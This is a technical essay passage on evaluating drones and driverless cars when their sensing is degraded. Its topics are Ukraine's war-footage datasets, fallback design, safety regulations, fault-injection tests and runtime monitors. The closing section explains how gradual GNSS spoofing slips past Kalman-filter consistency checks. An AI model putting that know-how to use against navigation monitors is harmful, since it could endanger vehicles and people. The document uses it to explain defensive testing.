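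Britain became the first foreign partner on 24 August, when the two governments signed a non-binding *Joint Declaration of Intent* that puts pilot projects first. A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. The ministry particularly wanted systems that keep working when communications are degraded or satellite navigation is unavailable, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. Denmark joined on 18 November, as Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). Access is free, but companies must license the resulting software to the Ukrainian army, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which retells a New York Times report.

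Two large collections are separate from these agreements. OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system, stores video from more than 15,000 drone crews, its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters (*Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*, ThePrint). Enabled Intelligence, an American data-labelling company, began offering its own collection in June 2026 (*Data from half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage*, DefenseScoop, 2026).

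| Collection | Holder | Size, by the holder's own count | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avengers Labs | Defence ministry | 5 million annotated frames | Approved Ukrainian and allied defence developers |
| Brave1 Dataroom | Defence ministry and partners | Not stated | Over 100 Ukrainian companies |
| OCHI | Non-profit | 2 million hours of video by late 2024 | Talks with some allies |
| Enabled Intelligence | American company | Over 500,000 hours of video | Defence companies, militaries, NATO members |

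News reports sometimes confuse the state portal with OCHI, or frames with videos. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) says the state portal has more than 2 million hours of footage, or 228 years, and receives over five terabytes of new data a day, almost exactly the numbers Dmitriev gave for OCHI in 2024. UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ* credits Avengers Labs with five million videos, but the ministry's count is of frames. At 30 frames a second, five million consecutive frames last about 46 hours, while five million one-minute clips would last about 83,000 hours.

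The number of flights matters more for testing than either figure, because frames from the same flight are so alike that they count as far fewer independent tests than there are frames. If the 5 million frames come from "tens of thousands" of flights, each flight supplied 50 to 500 on average.

### The case for using it elsewhere

Jamming and lost visibility are common in Ukraine and rare in most other places. If the recordings capture these conditions, the conditions have not changed since, and they affect sensors and tasks elsewhere in the same way, a system's results on Ukrainian data would be good evidence of how it will behave when something similar happens in the new setting.

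The first premise is the strongest. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes manual control and radio links as vulnerable to electronic warfare and lists sensor malfunctions in harsh weather among the obstacles to autonomy. The hypothetical delivery operator logged 48 jamming events in a year, only four of them severe. If just 1% of Enabled Intelligence's footage involved jamming, it would provide 5,000 hours of such footage.

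MIT Technology Review Japan's *戦場映像がAI訓練に、ウクライナ戦争が生んだ「新たな金脈」* argues more broadly that a battlefield supplies many exceptional situations that developers struggle to reproduce under controlled conditions, and that these are valuable for both civilian and military AI. The argument has some merit, because real events include combinations that fault injection usually leaves out, such as smoke, vibration and a failing radio link all occurring while the pilot is in a hurry.

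However, none of the holders gives the rate of jamming per flying hour or the share of frames with poor visibility. The data may well contain thousands of useful events, but a tester can't convert results on them to natural frequencies without knowing how often each condition appears in the set.

### Labels for objects, not for interference

It is much less clear whether the recordings capture degraded sensing in a usable form. The ministry lists only kinds of object in the Avengers Labs data: tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aircraft. The data come from daylight cameras and infrared sensors, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain was considering the data for decision support and identification, which again suggests object recognition.

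Some labels do describe conditions. UNIAN mentions tanks in winter and trucks at night, but also notes that much of the footage is raw. Like "snow" in K-Radar, "winter" does not indicate how severe the conditions were.

A jamming test needs the receiver's signal quality, the position it reported, its true position, and when the jamming began and ended. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that Ukraine collects electronic warfare data and sound recordings, but none of the announcements lists receiver logs or labelled jamming among the contents of Avengers Labs. The British competition includes lost satellite navigation, which suggests that officials expect the platform to help with it. Even without receiver data, the platform could supply the many images needed to train a drone to navigate by camera when GNSS fails.

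Testing such a drone's navigation would still require its true position. The ministry anonymises the data and delays their release to protect soldiers. Coordinates are an obvious thing to remove, so the released data may lack this ground truth.

The video can also mislead a tester, who may mistake a corrupted radio link for a blinded camera. OCHI stores the video that drones send back to their crews, so when interference corrupts the link, the stored picture breaks up even though the drone's camera had a clear view. This footage is a fair test for software on the ground, which would receive the damaged picture, but not for software on board, which would receive the clean one.

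If jamming brings the drone down, the transmitted video may be the only record, and it may stop just as the event begins. Many of the drones are expendable, so crews seldom have an onboard log to recover. The bias from missing logs is probably worse in this data than in data from a civilian fleet, and probably worst for strong jamming.

Cleaning the data also takes a lot of work. A developer who makes drones for Ukraine's National Guard and goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that enough properly labelled and cleaned data is harder to find than raw data.

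### Other places, equipment and opponents

The Norwegian trial gives little reason to expect results on interference to carry over automatically to other settings. Accuracy fell sharply between two areas of the same island, largely because of unfamiliar signal types. A network trained on Russian military jammers could similarly lose accuracy when it encounters a cheap jammer in a delivery van.

Conditions can differ considerably even within Ukraine. Another National Guard developer, "Jack", told Euromaidan Press that tracking at night with a thermal camera is different from tracking in daylight with an ordinary one, and that each scenario needs its own training and evaluation.

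Data on complete loss of satellite positioning transfers better to other settings. A navigation filter without GNSS drifts the same way in Ukraine as elsewhere if the inertial sensors and motion are similar. If Ukrainian logs record how errors grow before the signal disappears, how long outages last and how often the control link also fails, engineers could use those values to make fault injection more realistic. This may be the best use of the data for civilian operators, and it requires only summary statistics, not footage.

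A drone that copes with conditions in Ukraine can be expected to cope elsewhere if the new setting has the same kinds of event in milder form, but not if it has different kinds. For example, a drone that switches to its camera as soon as it loses GNSS might pass every test with heavy jamming and still follow a slow, plausible spoofing signal into a hillside, because it never loses GNSS and so never switches to the camera.

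The acceptable error and the right response to losing position also depend on the task. An error of 30 m may be harmless to a reconnaissance drone at altitude but is too large for a delivery drone landing in a garden. When a military drone loses its position, the crew may want it to carry on, while a civilian drone may have to land. Recorded frames support only open-loop tests, so they can't be used to establish which response works.

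Foreign developers can run closed-loop tests in Ukraine through a programme called Test in Ukraine. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), they can try out drones and other equipment in conditions close to combat and get feedback from front-line users. This answers the open-loop objection for that environment, but the terrain, the opponent and usually the task are still those of the war in Ukraine.

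### How quickly the data age

Unlike fog, an opponent adapts when engineers learn to see through its defences. CEPA gives the example of Russian vehicles with added cages, improvised armour or camouflage, which a model trained on older images may not recognise. The CSIS study concludes that recognition models need continuous updates from the field. Drone designs in Ukraine change every six weeks, according to C-UAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three year drone technology pact*, but this figure comes from a trade site and is best treated as a rough indication.

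Suppose 10% of the remaining conditions in a test set disappear from the front in each six-week cycle. After a year, only about 40% of the set would still be current. The delay that protects soldiers and the export checks both use up part of this useful life. LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026) reports that British companies had to pass both a selection and Ukrainian export control before they could start.

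The ministry responds by continually adding data, which helps training but complicates testing. If the test set changes between March and September, a higher score in September may reflect a better system or an easier set. A frozen set allows a fair comparison but gradually becomes outdated as the war changes. The ministry could keep one frozen set for comparisons and a second set of the latest recordings.

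It could also measure the ageing directly, by training a model on everything up to June and scoring it separately on July, August and September. If the scores fell steeply, allies would learn how often they must retrain, and publishing the three percentages would reveal no footage.

The age of the data matters less to civilian users. Dust, darkness and smoke look much the same from year to year, so a five-year-old recording is still useful if the camera is similar. Deliberate jamming and spoofing adapt, unlike accidental interference, so an airline or delivery company that worries about them shares the army's problem of ageing data, though to a lesser degree.

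### Results so far

The published results come from the same war as the data. Ukraine's defence ministry reports that the detection software trained on Avengers Labs data finds 70% of enemy targets in real time, by day and night, and processes more than 100,000 video streams a month. The ministry doesn't give a false alarm rate. It also doesn't break down the detection rate by visibility, so the rate in poor conditions could be much lower than 70%.

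Fakti.bg repeats one company head's claim that the false-signal rate was below 5% during training, which is a result on the platform's own data. The ministry says that real-world data from Brave1 Dataroom significantly improve accuracy, but it publishes no figures. LB.ua reports that three products developed with Avengers Labs are already in use at the front, which is encouraging but doesn't measure how well they perform.

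Civilian reuse of Ukrainian data is still a plan. The British government describes a pilot that combines the data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor for guarding military bases, and suggests that the system could later protect airports, prisons, railways and energy plants. The announcement includes no test results, and data from a buried cable would be of little use for testing how a drone performs in fog or under jamming.

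None of these announcements and reports includes a score for a system that developers trained or tested on Ukrainian data and then measured in another country. The British programme could produce such scores if all 12 companies tested their systems on the platform and then flew them in a jamming trial at home. Researchers could then compare the two rankings. With 12 systems, the rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.59 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the comparison would detect only fairly strong agreement between the rankings.

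### Testing on data that developers can't see

In United24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, Yurii Myronenko, the defence ministry's inspector general, explains that outside developers submit their training and validation code to the platform, which runs it. They never handle the footage themselves and can't copy or extract it.

Keeping the test set hidden helps with testing as well as secrecy. Developers can't study the test cases or quietly remove the ones their system gets wrong, and the ministry can score every company on the same material. The ministry still has to limit how often each company submits.

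The disadvantage is that developers can't check the labels. Suppose a detector disagrees with the labels on 80 frames out of 1,000. If the detector is right and the labels are wrong on 50 of those, its true error rate is 3%, not 8%, and a company that retrains it to agree with the labels will make it worse. Labeling errors are most likely in smoke and darkness, where an annotator working from the ordinary camera image may have missed something that a thermal camera shows clearly.

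Developers also can't tell what caused a failure by looking at it, since a missed object could result from weak software, a smoke-covered lens or a broken radio link. They can't see whether frames from the same flight are in both the training and test sets either.

Validation code could recover some of this information without exposing any images. It could measure the contrast and blur of each frame, then return the error rate at each level and the number of separate flights each rate is based on. It is unclear from the ministry's descriptions whether the platform allows such detailed outputs. Very fine breakdowns could reveal where or when a unit was flying, so the ministry has a legitimate reason to refuse some of them.

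United24 Media reports that large firms audit the platform every year, but describes those audits as covering security. Auditing the labels would be a separate and fairly small job. An inspector with clearance could draw one frame from each of 300 randomly chosen flights and check its label against the original recording. If all 300 labels were right, the rule of three would put the chance that a random frame from a random flight is mislabeled below 1%. A foreign regulator could rely on that figure without seeing the footage.

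## What failing safely requires

Recorded data, from Ukraine or anywhere else, can show how well a machine perceives its surroundings through jamming or smoke, but not where it ends up once it no longer perceives them well enough. That depends on its fallback, which needs to be tested separately.

A system fails safely if, for each class of event k and each severity s, the probability of harm given the event stays under a stated bound:

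P(harm | event of class k and severity s) ≤ b(k, s)

The left-hand side is pₖ from the earlier risk calculation, split by severity. The bound depends on how much risk the operator accepts and how often the event happens. If the operator accepts one harmful outcome from severe jamming per million flying hours, and severe jamming occurs once in 10,000 hours, the bound is 1 in 100. By the rule of three, about 300 independent severe jamming events without harm would support the claim that the system meets this bound.

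The operator also has to define harm and decide when to stop counting it. Harm should include injuries to other people, such as a driver who runs into a stopped car. The count should continue until the machine is somewhere it can stay or a person has taken charge of it.

A car could meet even a strict bound by pulling over at any slight change in conditions. Needless fallbacks add their own term to the total risk. If a car pulls over needlessly once in 100 hours, and one such stop in 100,000 ends in harm, these stops add 0.1 harmful outcomes per million hours. That risk is small, but passengers would soon tire of a service that stopped so often.

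### Stopping, carrying on and slowing down

A fail-safe system responds to a failure by giving up its task and moving to a state with little danger. The classic example is a railway signal that drops to red when it loses power, which works because a stopped train is fairly safe. A fail-operational system continues its task at full ability, at least for a while, usually because it has a backup component. Matternet's drone with two GNSS receivers is fail-operational against the loss of one receiver, but not against jamming, which affects both. Graceful degradation lies between these, with the system continuing at reduced ability, for example by flying more slowly or heading for the nearest landing site.

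HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering company, proposes defining degraded modes through minimum equipment lists. Each list names the subsystems that must be free of faults in a given mode, and a system can have several lists, each with its own permitted conditions. For the invented delivery drone, they might look like this:

| Mode | What must work | What the drone may do |
|---|---|---|
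| Normal | Both GNSS receivers, camera, radio link | Fly the full route at 19 m/s |
| Degraded | Camera navigation, height sensor | Fly to the nearest site at 8 m/s |
| Emergency | Inertial sensors, height sensor | Descend at once under power |

Testers can remove each item in turn and check that the drone enters the right mode. They can also look for gaps in the table, such as the missing row for a drone that loses GNSS to jamming while its height sensor is broken.

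### From detection to a stable end state

A fallback has to detect the degraded sensing in time, choose a suitable response, and carry it out until the machine reaches a minimal risk condition. Suppose a car detects 95% of events in time, chooses well in 99% of those, and then completes the manoeuvre 98% of the time:

0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.92

The chain fails in about 8% of events, although no single stage fails more than 5% of the time. Raising the detection rate to 99% would halve the overall failure rate to 4%, while making every decision correct would reduce it only to 7%.

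This multiplication is valid only if each rate applies to events in which the earlier stages succeeded. A team that measures the stages separately can get a very inaccurate answer. Suppose it measured the 98% in clear weather, by sending the car an artificial fault signal and watching it pull over. In real fog, the car needs its cameras and lidar to find the edge of the road and check that nobody is standing there, but the fog that triggered the fallback has degraded both. If the manoeuvre then succeeds only 80% of the time, the chain fails in 25% of events.

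A broken chain doesn't always lead to harm, and a completed one doesn't always prevent it. If 5% of broken chains and 0.1% of completed ones end in harm, the probability of harm is

0.08 × 5% + 0.92 × 0.1% ≈ 0.5%

Standards for the stopping manoeuvre cover only part of failing safely. ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) sets minimum requirements for stopping in a traffic lane or on the shoulder, but excludes the detection methods that trigger the stop. A car could meet those requirements and still drive into fog without detecting it.

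The right end state is also debatable. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated driving, defines this state as a stable, stopped one that reduces the risk of a crash. This definition suits cars better than drones, which can hover only until their batteries run down.

Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the attainable condition, which a car can reach given the limits of its driving system, from the expected condition, which it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle. A car that stops in its lane because it can't detect the empty shoulder beside it has reached the attainable condition but not the expected one. Testers should score against the expected condition, because scoring against the attainable one would set an easier test for a less capable car.

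### Fallbacks that cause harm

Stopping in a live lane is the simplest fallback for a car, but it is sometimes dangerous. In the earlier fog, where drivers can see 50 m, a driver following at 80 km/h needs 72 m to stop and would hit the stationary car at about 53 km/h. If the car continued at 30 km/h, the driver would need a gap of only about 33 m to slow to the same speed, and could avoid a collision. The car can stop in 15 m from 30 km/h, so it can continue safely if its sensors still detect the lane and any obstacles over that distance. If they don't, stopping may be the better choice, and hazard lights would give following drivers more warning.

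Many drones fly home automatically when they lose their radio link, which is sensible unless someone is also spoofing their position. If a false signal puts the reported position 2 km east of the true one, the drone will fly until its reported position matches home, then land 2 km west of it. A safer fallback uses sensors that the spoofing doesn't affect, such as a camera for finding clear ground. Landing immediately can also hurt someone, so the right choice depends on what is below the drone.

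The best-known case of a harmful fallback is the Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the taxi then classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

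Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, found that several errors led the car to continue instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car failed to detect the woman's location and was wrong about both its own position and which part of it had hit her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise says this was partly because the regulator accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging.

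The fallback chain in this crash is the same as it would be in fog or glare, though neither was reported to have played a part. The car detected an impact, chose the wrong response and carried it out. The software had identified a minor side impact, and clearing the lane after one protects other traffic, so the rule was reasonable for that kind of crash. The mistake was to apply it without establishing where the pedestrian was. After an impact, a car that can't rule out a person underneath should stay still until someone checks, even if it is blocking the road. A test that scored only the car's final position would have missed the injury, because the harm happened while the car was moving there.

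Fallbacks can also fail because many machines need them at once. Suppose 60 driverless taxis share five remote assistants, and each request takes three minutes. If each taxi asks for help once in ten hours, six requests arrive in an average hour and hardly anyone waits. If a fog bank makes all 60 ask together, the last taxi waits 33 minutes. A fallback that works for one taxi may leave dozens blocking the same streets, including streets that ambulances need. Drones compete in a similar way for landing pads and airspace.

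Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights and many Waymo taxis stopped in the road. Waymo later said that a surge in requests for remote confirmation had caused delays. The taxis' sensors were working, but the same event affected all of them, as a jammer or a storm would. Testers should therefore report the probability of harm together with the number of machines that the event affects. An operator can measure that number by injecting the same event into every machine in a simulated fleet.

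### What the rules require and leave open

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The driver may attend to other things but must take over on request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car waits at least ten seconds after the request before beginning a minimum risk manoeuvre. It must stop in the lowest-risk place circumstances allow, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s².

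The ten-second wait makes this partly a fail-operational rule. A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 361 m in that time and another 163 m while braking, so it may have to drive itself for more than half a kilometre after issuing a takeover request. It may slow down during the wait, and the regulation requires it to match its speed to the weather and to what its sensors can detect. The manoeuvre can begin immediately after a severe failure, but losing a single sensor counts as severe only if something else also makes the system unsafe.

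Cars may use the system above 60 km/h only if they can change lanes during the manoeuvre. The regulation also specifies what to do when the lane beside the car appears empty. The software has to treat the edge of its rearward detection range as if a fast car were there, travelling at up to 160 km/h. It should aim not to make that car brake harder than 3.7 m/s². If v is the car's own speed, Δv is the difference between the two speeds, and the target lane is for slower traffic, the view to the rear must reach at least

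d = 0.4 Δv + Δv² / (2 × 3.7) + 0.5 v

For a car travelling at 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 130 km/h, d is 58 m. At 60 km/h, d is 124 m because the other car closes in faster. If fog or spray cuts the rearward range to 60 m, a car that has already slowed to 60 km/h can't meet this condition and may have to stop in its lane. The assumptions for moving onto the hard shoulder are milder, so a car next to one has a better chance of getting out of traffic.

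A broader regulation, No. 185, will cover automated driving systems that perform the whole driving task. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved it in June 2026. Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, governments have six months to object, and the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had expected it to take effect in about a month. A parallel global technical regulation serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it doesn't automatically change American law.

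The new rules call for performance at least as good as a competent human driver's. They rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the drafting record in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, confirms that the draft technical regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements. A manufacturer therefore has to choose its own bound on harm for each kind of event and persuade the authorities to accept it.

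The new texts call the end state a "mitigated risk condition". UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed guide to the rules, notes that they specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. Its examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. This flexibility is sensible because the best place to stop depends on the road, but it lets two manufacturers report the same success for outcomes with very different levels of risk.

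SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering standards body, identifies a related gap in reporting. The regulation doesn't require a report when a vehicle stops in an unsafe place or when conflicts with other road users occur during the manoeuvre, and it doesn't define "unsafe place". A crash like Cruise's would presumably have to be reported anyway, but a near miss on the way to the kerb might not appear in the official figures.

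Officials are still working on these questions. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks the negotiations, lists a British paper from September on how to define the condition, how to assess its risk and what a vehicle must do afterwards. Another, from October, suggests possible new requirements for cases where expected remote support doesn't arrive. These would address part of the problem of simultaneous fallbacks. Governments may not adopt the guidance until March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so the regulation could take effect first.

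ASTM International's standard F3269 describes run-time assurance for aircraft. A complex function that engineers can't fully verify, such as a neural network, controls the aircraft in normal flight. A simpler monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits. If it is, a switch gives control to a simpler recovery function. Engineers need to prove only that the monitor, switch and recovery function are reliable, which is much easier than verifying the network. But these parts also need trustworthy data. If the monitor gets the drone's position only from a spoofed receiver, it will show the drone inside its corridor even as the drone crosses the boundary.

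UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for autonomous products. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists many hazards and pitfalls that the argument should address and requires independent assessment, but doesn't set a pass mark for performance. A developer could use it to organise the argument for a claim such as "severe fog leads to harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 events". The argument's value would depend on whether the assessor challenged its weak points, including any assumption that detection and pulling over fail independently.

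### Testing a fallback in closed loop

A fallback changes where the machine goes, so its main test has to be closed-loop. Testers need to inject the event into a running simulator or a real vehicle and keep the test going after the machine stops. Replaying recordings corrupted with a toolkit like the one from Possenti and colleagues isn't enough, because the recorded data can't change with the machine's path.

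When a fault is injected matters as much as how severe it is. If a five-second lane change is the only dangerous moment in a ten-minute drive, there is a 43% chance that 100 injections at random times will all miss it. Testers should inject faults at such moments, including take-off, landing and the middle of a turn, and weight the results by how often each occurs in service. They should also restore the signal halfway through some fallbacks, since a drone that keeps switching between landing and resuming its route may be in more danger than one that does either.

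Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car crossing a junction without traffic lights, where five other vehicles had right of way. In 9,661 of the 18,356 simulations, they injected errors into the information that reached the car's control software, rather than corrupting the camera or lidar. They hid vehicles, added false ones, blanked out a region 40 to 60 degrees wide, rotated or scaled positions, or delayed the data by about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds.

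Hidden vehicles, blank regions, rotated positions, false vehicles and delays all significantly increased the odds of a collision. Scaling the other vehicles' distances reduced the safety margin but didn't significantly increase collisions. This may be because the scaling could make traffic appear either nearer or further away, and a car that perceives traffic as nearer may wait. The result for false vehicles shows that an error can cause a crash even when it seems likely to make a car more cautious.

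These experiments test how the control software responds to bad information, but they do not measure how well a complete fallback works. They start from the simulator's true positions and cover only one kind of junction. An injection rate of 1% also means different things in the two kinds of test. In the intermittent tests, software could inject an error in every cycle of about 14.5 milliseconds, so a 1% probability produced an error about every 1.5 seconds, which is too often to count as a rare event. In the permanent tests, 1% meant that about one run in 100 had the error from start to finish.

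Nascimento and colleagues ended each run when the car crossed safely, caused a collision or stopped indefinitely because it found no safe gap. Indefinite stops need a separate count, because a car that never moves again avoids a collision at the junction but may cause one behind it. For each run, testers should record the end state, the time taken to reach it, the closest approach to other people and any harm. Here are invented results for 200 injected fog events:

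| End state | Runs | Runs with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Continued safely at lower speed | 120 | 0 |
| Parked off the road | 50 | 0 |
| Stopped in a live lane | 20 | 2 |
| Failed to respond | 10 | 3 |

A developer could report that the fallback worked in 190 of 200 runs, or 95%. Harm occurred in 5 of the 200 runs, or 2.5%, and the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability is about 5% if the runs are independent. Two of the five harmful outcomes followed a completed stop, so better detection alone wouldn't have prevented them. The car also needs a way to get out of the lane, or to keep moving slowly until it can.

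Simulation can cover thousands of combinations, but its fog, tyres and human drivers are approximations. The developer should therefore repeat a sample of the runs, including some that passed, on a closed track, with dummies in place of people and remotely driven cars as the traffic behind. If the real car takes six seconds to leave its lane and the simulated one took four, the developer should correct the simulator and run the tests again.

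## Detecting degraded sensing in time

A system can start a fallback only after it detects that its sensing is degraded. A runtime monitor watches the system in use and raises an alarm when the system's sensing or outputs can't be trusted. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing robots, notes that detecting an anomaly achieves nothing if the response comes too late to intervene safely.

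### How much warning a car needs

A car travelling at speed v, which brakes at a rate a after a delay t, stops in a distance of

d = vt + v² / (2a)

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the stopping distance d is 15 + 75 = 90 m. If fog cuts visibility to 60 m, the car must travel at 24 m/s or less to stop within the distance it can see. A car that enters this fog at 30 m/s and meets a stationary lorry at the limit of its view will hit the lorry at 19 m/s (68 km/h).

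Slowing from 30 to 24 m/s takes three seconds at a gentle 2 m/s². With the half-second delay, the alarm has to come 3.5 seconds, or 96 m, before the car reaches fog that thick. A monitor that averages its readings over two seconds to suppress noise may use up another 60 m.

### Recall, false alarms and warning time

Recall is the share of degraded events or frames that trigger an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal minutes or frames that trigger one. Both depend on the monitor's threshold, so researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which covers all thresholds. It equals the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen degraded case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A monitor that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1.

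Warning time is the interval between the alarm and the moment when sensing falls below what the task needs. It is negative if the alarm comes after that moment. The other three measures may not reveal this. Suppose each bank of fog lasts 60 seconds and a monitor always raises its alarm three seconds after the car enters it. Its recall is 95% of frames and 100% of events, but every alarm is late. Some Tesla crashes have also involved late warnings.

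Satellite navigation engineers include a deadline for the alarm in their measure of risk. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017) defines integrity risk as the probability that a threat is present and no alarm comes within a set time to alert. If that limit is six seconds, an alarm after seven seconds counts as a miss. If a monitor can't keep this risk low enough, the system has to treat the monitor as unavailable.

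As with the earlier jamming detector, false alarms can outnumber real ones when events are rare. Suppose sensing is degraded in one minute out of 10,000, and a monitor has 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per minute. In 10,000 minutes it raises an average of 0.95 real alarms and about 10 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. Perfect recall would barely change that figure. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 minutes.

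A high AUROC doesn't guarantee such a rate. If a monitor had an AUROC of 0.99 and its scores followed two bell curves of equal width, one for normal cases and one for degraded cases, it would catch only a third of degraded cases at a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the car does in response. Ten a week may be tolerable if each only makes the car slow to 24 m/s, but not if each stops it on a motorway. Testers also have to label whether the sensing was degraded, because a car that slows in time may have no failure to record. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that an alarm isn't false just because the failure was prevented.

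### Signal-quality checks

The simplest monitors measure the quality of each sensor's data. A GPS receiver can check its signal-to-noise ratio and the number of satellites, and camera software can measure contrast and blur. According to PX4's *使用 ECL EKF* ("Using the ECL EKF"), the autopilot uses GPS positions only if the signal passes its quality checks. These kinds of checks can detect jamming, dirt and fog, but they miss a spoofed signal of normal strength, a camera that repeats its last good frame, and a camera that vibration has turned to one side but that still produces sharp images.

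Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a network to estimate the severity of 12 kinds of degradation from a single image, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula combines them into a health score:

H = (1 − s₁)^w₁ × (1 − s₂)^w₂ × …

where s is a severity and w is a weight, such as 1.30 for fog and 1.84 for something blocking the lens. Because the terms multiply, one severe problem is enough to bring the score close to zero. With fog alone, H drops below the warning threshold of 0.8 at a severity of about 0.16.

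Aher added the degradations artificially to clear driving images and compared the warnings with the performance of the YOLOv8 detector. For the seven kinds of degradation that reduced the detector's score by at least 20%, the warning came an average of 0.47 severity units earlier. The margin was 0.50 for fog and 0.10, a single step in the test, for motion blur.

A warning measured in severity units can't be compared with a braking time until someone specifies how fast conditions change. A warning of 0.50 units gives the car five minutes if fog thickens from 0 to 1 over ten minutes, but only one second if the car drives into a fog bank and the same change takes two seconds. The monitor also raised alarms for the other five kinds of degradation, which never reduced the detector's score by 20%. An operator might call those alarms cautious or false, depending on what they cause the car to do.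 On real photographs of fog, rain and snow, the network identified the weather with a balanced accuracy of 84%, but nobody had measured the true severity in those images.

*Sensor Degradation Detection Algorithm for Automated Driving Systems* (Darab and Witcher, 2023) describes a project, funded partly by the US Department of Transportation, that looked for degradation in lidar, radar and GPS data. The team chose 100 events from Virginia Tech's records of ordinary people's driving. They started with 8,960 crashes, near-crashes and similar events, which formed 1,078 combinations of factors such as weather, road shape, traffic and type of incident. They then removed near-duplicates, ranked the remaining combinations and took the top 100.

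These events supplied realistic traffic but weren't recordings of degraded sensors. The team rebuilt them in a simulator, varied them to produce 1,155 runs, and added rain effects based on tests with real sensors. It left out cameras to limit the work. Natural events would have been hard to find for some conditions, since fog alone appears in only 0.5% of the 41,539 records the team considered.

A neural network then classified each signal as normal or degraded with 70.4% accuracy. Guessing would have been right about half the time, because the data contained a normal and a degraded version of each run. *ADS Sensor Degradation Testing, Modeling, and Detection* (Huggins, 2022) explains that the network often classed light rain as no rain because it had only two possible answers, while the rain varied continuously. The 70.4% figure may be too high, because the team split the data at random,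 which could have put variants of the same event in both the training and validation sets. The team also replayed runs step by step to measure the network's reaction time, but the first 44 results were so poor that it didn't test the rest.

### Consistency between sensors

A second kind of monitor compares sensors with each other. The Kalman filter already does this whenever it compares a GNSS position with its own prediction. The difference between them is the innovation. If the uncertainties of the prediction and measurement are σₚ and σₘ, the innovation should have a variance of σₚ² + σₘ². The normalised innovation test is then

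r = innovation² / (g² (σₚ² + σₘ²))

where g is the number of standard deviations that the filter tolerates. It rejects the measurement if r exceeds 1. ArduPilot, another open-source drone autopilot, logs ratios of this type. Values below 0.3 are typical in flight with good sensors, according to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*.

With uncertainties of 2 m and 1 m, as in the earlier example, the innovation has a standard deviation of 2.2 m. At one measurement a second, setting g to 3 would reject a good measurement about every six minutes. Setting it to 5 makes such rejections very rare but lets through any disagreement up to 11.2 m. A false position that suddenly jumps 30 m gives r = 900 / (25 × 5), or 7.2, so the filter rejects it.

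A slow drift gets through. Take the earlier spoofing example, in which the reported position moves by 0.5 m every second. The filter follows each false measurement by a fraction K of the innovation, so the next prediction is already wrong in the same direction. The innovation stops growing when each correction matches each new shift:

K × innovation = 0.5 m

With K = 0.8, it settles at about 0.6 m and r is 0.003. After a minute the drone is 30 m off course, but r is so low that its sensors appear to agree almost perfectly. A full filter can hide the attack even better, because it also adjusts its other estimates. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* explains that GPS positions can correct the estimates of speed, tilt and gyroscope error, so false positions can corrupt all three. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026)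 warns that spoofing that imitates natural drift can evade monitors with fixed thresholds.

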